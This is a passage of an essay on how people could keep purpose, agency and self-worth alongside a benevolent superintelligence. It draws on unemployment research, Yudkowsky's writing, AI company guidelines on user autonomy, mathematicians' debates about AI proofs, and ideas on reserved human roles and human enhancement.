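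Some of the evidence is against him. *Psychological and physical well-being during unemployment* found that the unemployment rate made no difference to how badly unemployment affected people's mental health. Nearly every family in Marienthal lost its work in the same year, and the whole village grew apathetic. In the Rohingya camps, only about one participant in nine had worked in the previous month, so there was little shame in being idle, yet most were depressed and a small job still helped. Poverty and violence could explain much of the misery in both places, but any protection that came from being out of work together was not enough to prevent it.

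In the benevolent case, company would be easier to find, because friends and family could be free every day. Unemployed people now have few people to spend a weekday with while their friends are at work. The sociologists Cristobal Young and Chaeyoon Lim reported in 2014 that Americans without jobs feel better at weekends, by almost as much as people with jobs do. The unemployed have no work to rest from, so the most likely reason is that their friends and families are free too.

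Shared purpose is the one item on Jahoda's list that would be harder to replace if nobody's work were needed. A superintelligence could help people plan their weeks, find activities and meet one another, but it couldn't make them useful while doing everything better than they could. People who lose their jobs today can look for somebody else who needs them. A laid-off bus driver can take his mother to her hospital appointments, and she would have trouble getting there without him. With a superintelligence, the car would drive itself and a machine would help her up the steps, so she would no longer need her son to come, though she might still want him to.

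## Can helpful AI be designed and used so that people keep purpose and agency?

When the bus driver's mother has a hospital appointment, an AI could send a car and a machine to help her up the steps. It could also first ask whether she would like her son to come. Asking takes almost no effort, and it might give him a reason to get up that morning. Other remedies would take far more effort from companies, professions or whole countries. A remedy may also help people who feel outthought by AI without making them needed, or make people needed without putting them in charge.

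### A superintelligence that sets the rules and leaves people alone

Yudkowsky, who complained that the Culture's Minds leave its humans without a leading role, soon suggested a way round the problem. His *Free to Optimize* (2009) begins with the legal principle that courts should follow earlier decisions, even if today's judges could think of better ones. This makes the law predictable, so people can sign a contract or start a business knowing which rules will apply. He thinks a superintelligence could help people in a similar way.

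He sees two ways powerful help can weaken people. The first is by breaking the link between what they choose and what happens to them. For example, suppose an AI's goal is for someone to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that she will earn $999,750 by herself, so it gives her $250. She seems to have earned nearly all the money, but if the AI had predicted that she would do nothing, it would have given her the whole million. The second is by being so reliable that people stop trying, like some children who grow up with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund.

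| What the AI does | Her total if she works | Her total if she does nothing | Difference her work makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $999,750 | $0 | $999,750 |
| Tops her up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Gives her $1,000,000 regardless | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 | $999,750 |

On this view, the AI that gives her a million dollars interferes less with her life than the one that gives her $250. The last column is close to Maier and Seligman's measure of control. It also suggests that a basic income paid to everyone would preserve more agency than a guarantee that tops up people's incomes to a fixed level.

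Yudkowsky proposes that the AI improve the rules of the world and then stop meddling. The rules would have to be stable, and simple enough for people to use. People know that gravity has no exceptions, for example, so they learn how it works and build better aeroplanes. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he imagined the superintelligence fading into the background after setting up the rules, and finally vanishing when people no longer needed it.

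This would help somewhat with all three claims. People would rarely meet the cleverer mind, and Nozick thought distant success was easy to ignore. They would be needed for whatever the rules left undone. They would run their own lives, although a republican would say they still had a master as long as the AI could come back. If it could never come back, they would have no master, but they would lose their best protection against somebody building a worse AI.

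One reader of *Free to Optimize* doubted that the rules could be simple. Even with a rule that nobody may be seriously injured, something has to decide whether it forbids a rugby tackle or a risky home birth. If only a superintelligence could apply the rules, people would still be living under its judgement.

A more serious objection is that an AI that holds back lets people suffer. Yudkowsky accepts this for disease, and says he wouldn't care whether he or an AI cured cancer as long as it was cured. An AI could prevent the worst harms and leave people to handle minor ones, but many harms fall between the two. Suppose an AI could spare a woman ten years in a miserable marriage with one honest sentence, but keeps quiet so that she can live her own life. It has decided for her that making her own mistake is worth ten years of unhappiness. It also treats her like a child if it refuses to give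 its opinion when she asks.

If people can switch the AI's help on whenever they like, they know it is there, which brings back the trust-fund problem. Yudkowsky rejects having the AI pretend that it won't help and then step in during an emergency, because people want to steer their lives, not just believe that they do. There may be no way to hold back help that avoids both paternalism and the temptation to rely on it. The best compromise is probably to let people set the limits themselves, in advance, and have the AI make them wait a little before they can change them.

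People might also feel that a challenge is fake if it exists only because something more powerful permits it, though wilderness parks give some reason to doubt this. These parks exist because governments decided not to build roads through them, yet few hikers think their walks are fake. But a hiker who lay all night with a broken ankle would feel differently if she learned that rangers had a helicopter nearby and had chosen not to send it because they wanted her to be self-reliant.

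### Coaching before answering

An assistant can hold back on a small scale by asking a student what she has tried and only then giving her the answer. The experiments on AI assistance suggest that hints do less damage than answers, at least for people who choose to ask for hints.

Coaching seems most useful for personal tasks that people will eventually have to do themselves. If a man wants to write to a brother he hasn't spoken to for six years, an assistant could ask what he most wants his brother to know, and let him write the letter. Writing it himself would better prepare him to talk when his brother rang. But a widow filling in a tax form at midnight needs the form done, and asking her what she has tried would be unkind. An assistant therefore has to know whether a person wants to learn to do a task or just wants it done, and the simplest way to find out is to ask.

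This might protect self-efficacy, and it leaves the decision with the user. It does little about redundancy, because the user knows that the assistant could have written the letter in a second.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to do

Two of the largest AI companies have written rules about this. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the document around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

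日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese comparison of the old and new versions of the Model Spec, describes what this involves. If a user has said that she wants to learn a skill and then asks GPT to do the work, GPT should briefly explain the trade-off and let her choose whether to hand the task over or work on it together. It shouldn't answer a request for help with an unwanted lecture. Where it suits her goals, GPT should encourage her relationships with other people rather than replace them.

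In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who once asked GPT not to let her order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. Under OpenAI's rules, GPT should ask whether she means to make an exception or would like to wait a while before deciding. Ordering the cake without comment would break the rules, and so would flatly refusing. Pettit's Andrea, who gave Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard, wanted him to be stricter than this. GPT orders the cake after one question if the user still wants it, which protects her control over the present decision but does less to help her keep to her earlier plan.

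OpenAI is trying to avoid an AI that assumes it knows what people really want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning that a model is "substituting its own judgment" if it privately decides what someone "really" wants. GPT may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of what he would eventually decide as a decision he has already made. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. The woman about to make a bad marriage is a hard case, and OpenAI's approach suggests that GPT should tell her what she may have overlooked and then help with the wedding.

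The new Spec is also relevant to Sparrow's complaint that nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. OpenAI wants GPT to cooperate when people with the proper authority monitor, correct, replace or shut it down, even if GPT is confident that they are wrong. No user or developer can switch this rule off. If a superintelligence reliably followed it, people could still replace it or shut it down as a last resort. But the authority to do so mostly belongs to OpenAI, which writes the Spec, so ordinary users would still depend on a power they didn't control.

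Anthropic relies more on judgement than on rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the character and values that the company wants Claude to have. Under it, dependence on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, in which case Claude should just provide it. If they have said that they want to get better at programming, Claude should take that into account. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give that support while showing that it cares about them having other people to turn to.

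Askell and colleagues apply a similar test to advice. People can sensibly trust a good doctor or an encyclopedia without checking everything, as long as their trust would fall if the source became unreliable. They want people's trust in AI to work the same way. This is hard to achieve with a superintelligence, because people who can't follow its reasoning may not notice when it goes wrong.

Both companies also worry about models holding back too much, and neither would want its model to withhold a cure so that a researcher could find it herself. Askell and colleagues write that being unhelpful is never automatically safe and usually has downsides, and that moralising and paternalism are disrespectful. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives respect for human autonomy as a reason for training models to follow instructions.

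Small acts of reliance can also add up, so a person may endorse each one on reflection and still regret the total. To notice this, an assistant would occasionally have to look at her life as a whole and ask whether she was happy with the pattern, which would require it to know a great deal about her.

These documents describe the companies' aims, not the effects on users. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic likewise warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution. Even perfect compliance wouldn't show that the rules help users, because nobody knows whether an assistant that offers to work alongside people leaves them more confident after a year. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations with Claude from the month before Anthropic published the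 constitution, so their results could serve as a baseline. Repeating the study could show whether Claude now takes over fewer personal decisions, but not whether its users feel more capable.

Companies also have commercial reasons to limit coaching. Users in that study tended to approve of conversations that could disempower them, and a student who finds one assistant tiresome can switch to another. OpenAI calls its new guidance on agency a default, and developers can change most defaults, so a company selling a homework app may be free to turn the coaching off. A benevolent superintelligence wouldn't need to attract customers, but people will form their habits before one exists.

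### Mathematicians who decide what counts

A profession can also try to shape its own future. The Princeton mathematician Mark Braverman thinks his colleagues spend too much time asking what will happen to mathematics and should ask what they want to happen. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, warns that many people in the field already talk as though humans were certain to become irrelevant. He calls this resignation contagious and thinks it drains the energy mathematicians need to steer their subject. He offers no measurements, but the idea is plausible. A student who hears professors say that the field is finished is less likely to organise a seminar, and the reduced activity then discourages the next student.

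Braverman argues that proving a hard theorem used to settle whether the work mattered. Now that machines can produce proofs in bulk, mathematicians have to decide openly what is worth doing. He readily accepts that this is moving the goalposts, but compares it to valuers marking down gold after someone discovers how to make it, which nobody would call cheating. Most theorems have no practical use, so their importance has always come from people. In his view, humans are the reference point for what matters in mathematics, not "a runner being chased".

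The carpenters in Suits's utopia deceived themselves about whose houses were better, but Braverman openly admits that machines can prove theorems. He says that people may still decide what they care about. A superintelligence could predict that decision, or even suggest a better one, but he is right that if it made the decision for them, the values would no longer be theirs. The danger is that mathematicians would start to accept its suggestions without much thought. Braverman would guard against this by keeping plenty of people doing mathematics, since a community that had stopped would be a poor judge of what was interesting.

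Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT have worked out what such a change might mean in practice. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, want the profession to give up its "ownership culture", in which mathematicians build careers by being first to publish a result. They would rather reward understanding, judgement and the ability to explain things. They propose several changes:

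- Hiring committees would stop treating papers as decisive evidence of ability and rely more on talks and long mathematical discussions with candidates.
- Graduate students would face more oral examinations, and mentoring and joint work would count for more.
- Research labs would combine group thinking among people with careful use and checking of AI.
- Mathematicians who refuse to use AI, whom they call "AI-vegan", would keep their colleagues' respect.

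An hour spent explaining a theorem at a whiteboard compares a job candidate with other people, as a chess rating does, even if an AI could explain the theorem better. That should make being outthought by AI less demoralising. It should also ease the dread of losing a race to AI, since a person can still come to understand something that an AI understood first.

Etingof and Gerovitch are less convincing about whether anyone would need mathematicians. They expect people to go on choosing and ranking questions, but admit that AI may become better at this too. Their stronger arguments are that mathematics is part of human culture, which machines can't carry on for us, and that students will want human teachers because people are social. Many young mathematicians in the MIT survey would rather leave the profession than spend their careers only explaining AI's findings, so a profession redesigned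 in this way might suit different people from those now in it.

Tarik Aougab, a mathematician at Haverford College, argues in *Navigating the AI crisis* (2026) that what matters is giving people the time and means to think about mathematics and make it their own, and that the career is only a way of providing this. He suggests that losing the profession might not be so bad if it came with a real universal basic income, which is more or less guaranteed in the benevolent case. He says that machines could not do all of mathematics, just as they could not do all of dancing, because he sees mathematics as something people do.

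Fields can take this approach if they set their own goals. A choir, a local history society or a church could decide to value people doing the activity themselves. An oncology department couldn't, because its patients want to live and its doctors have no right to make their own depth of understanding the goal of cancer medicine. Most people today work in jobs like this, where somebody else's need sets the standard. By comparison, Braverman puts the number of research mathematicians in American universities at about 8,000, or roughly one in 20,000 American workers.

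Part of his idea does carry over, because even a hospital has to make choices that medicine can't settle. Patients and staff could decide whether an extra month of life is worth a harsh treatment, or whether visitors may stay all night. These decisions would leave people in charge but give few of them much to do. A nurse who used to work 40 hours a week might be needed for only two meetings a year.

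Braverman also thinks society should keep many mathematically trained people in government, industry and ordinary life, so that humans can supervise the machines instead of deferring blindly to their results. He calls this defence in depth. It gives mathematicians a practical purpose, much like Sahai's, for as long as their supervision can catch mistakes. Once the AI was reliably right and they couldn't follow its work, supervising it would serve little purpose.

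### Work that a society keeps for people

Societies could reserve some roles for humans by law or custom, as they already do for juries and as chess federations do for tournaments. But such rules can create jobs without giving the people in them a purpose. In 1949 New Jersey banned drivers from filling their own petrol tanks, and it kept the ban for more than seventy years. The ban gave attendants work, but drivers in other states filled their own tanks without difficulty.

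Roles in contests are the easiest to keep for people, because spectators come to see people play. An organiser gains nothing by secretly entering a machine, and a rival league of computers doesn't take the audience away. But contests mostly help the few who are good at them, and they do more to give those people a goal than to make them needed.

Most other roles would come under pressure, even from people who support them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hospital run by people loses 3 patients in every 1,000 and one run by AI loses 1. If the human-run hospital treats 50,000 patients a year, 100 more of them die each year than would die under AI care. People nearby may admire the human-run hospital, but they would take their own children to the other one. After a few years, the human-run hospital would have to close or force patients to use it. People would still want the better doctor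 in the benevolent case, even though money would matter less than it does now because no company would need to cut its wage bill.

Rivalry between countries could have the same effect, as Kulveit and colleagues argue in their work on gradual disempowerment. A country that insisted on human ministers and officials might make slower and worse decisions than one that didn't. It would be safe only if its neighbours had the same rule or could be trusted not to take advantage. Chess has an international federation that can enforce its ban on computers, but governments would first have to agree on an equivalent. A benevolent superintelligence could help them keep such an agreement, though human government would then depend on the AI's protection.

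People can also keep public offices but stop making the decisions. A mayor who follows the AI's advice on every vote will probably get better roads than one who thinks for herself, and voters will notice. After several elections, the mayors might all still be human but leave every decision to AI. A law could require a mayor to explain each decision in her own words and answer questions without help, much as Etingof and Gerovitch would examine their students. She would then at least have to understand the decisions, and citizens would have someone they could argue with and remove.

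Care work seems the most natural role to keep for people, because those who need care often want a human being. But they don't always want one for the tasks that carers do today. An old man may prefer a machine to wash him because it is less embarrassing, but want his daughter to visit and play cards. A law that made him accept a human nurse would be using him to give the nurse a purpose. It would be better to give everyone the right to ask for a person, and to make sure people have the time and money to respond.

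If people shared the remaining work, more of them could benefit, since Kamerāde and colleagues found that working one day a week provides much of the benefit of a job. If a fifth of today's working hours still required humans, everyone who now works five days a week could work one. Sharing would need rules too, since the most sought-after people would otherwise get most of the work.

### Keeping pace by changing people

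If machines outthink people, people could try to become cleverer through drugs, genetic changes or computers connected to the brain. In principle, this would do the most to solve the problem of control, because someone who understood the AI's reasons could check them and argue back. A group of such people might be able to overrule it.

Enhancement does less for self-worth. As Nozick said of Trotsky's prediction, people wouldn't be proud of an ability that everyone had. They also wouldn't have earned it. A translator who woke up able to speak forty languages would be much more useful to her clients, but on Bradford's account she would have achieved nothing, because gaining the ability wasn't difficult. She might miss the pride she took in her two languages, which had taken her twenty years to learn. Enhancement could do more for pride in the species. If the greatest physicists were enhanced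 humans, ordinary people could still share the credit, provided they thought of those physicists as their own kind.

Keeping up with machines also conflicts with remaining oneself. In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky says he prefers to think about changing people's surroundings before changing people, and would take personal improvement slowly. But if an AI's ability doubled every year and a person's doubled every two years, the AI would pull ahead by a factor of 32 within a decade (2¹⁰ ÷ 2⁵). To keep up, she would have to change as fast as the AI, and soon most of her thinking might happen in parts she wasn't born with. Anders would probably have seen this as an extreme form of Promethean shame, with people so embarrassed at having been born that they had themselves remade.

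If a person were enhanced to keep up with AI, demoralisation would depend more on whether she felt like the same person than on the old philosophical question of whether she was. Adults don't usually mourn the ten-year-olds they once were, and gradual enhancement might feel like growing up. The AI could also slow down to let people catch up, although they would then be keeping pace only because it allowed them to.

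Enhancing themselves wouldn't make people needed either. A woman who made herself as clever as the AI could cure a disease, but she would be one of billions of excellent minds, and the AI would have cured it without her.

People who refused enhancement could end up worse off than if nobody had it. Today a grandmother who isn't clever can tell herself that the AI that outthinks her is only a machine. If her grandchildren had all enhanced themselves, people she loved would outthink her too, and she would be unable to follow their conversation at dinner. She could enhance herself as well, but it would be hard to call that a free choice if refusing meant losing her family's company.
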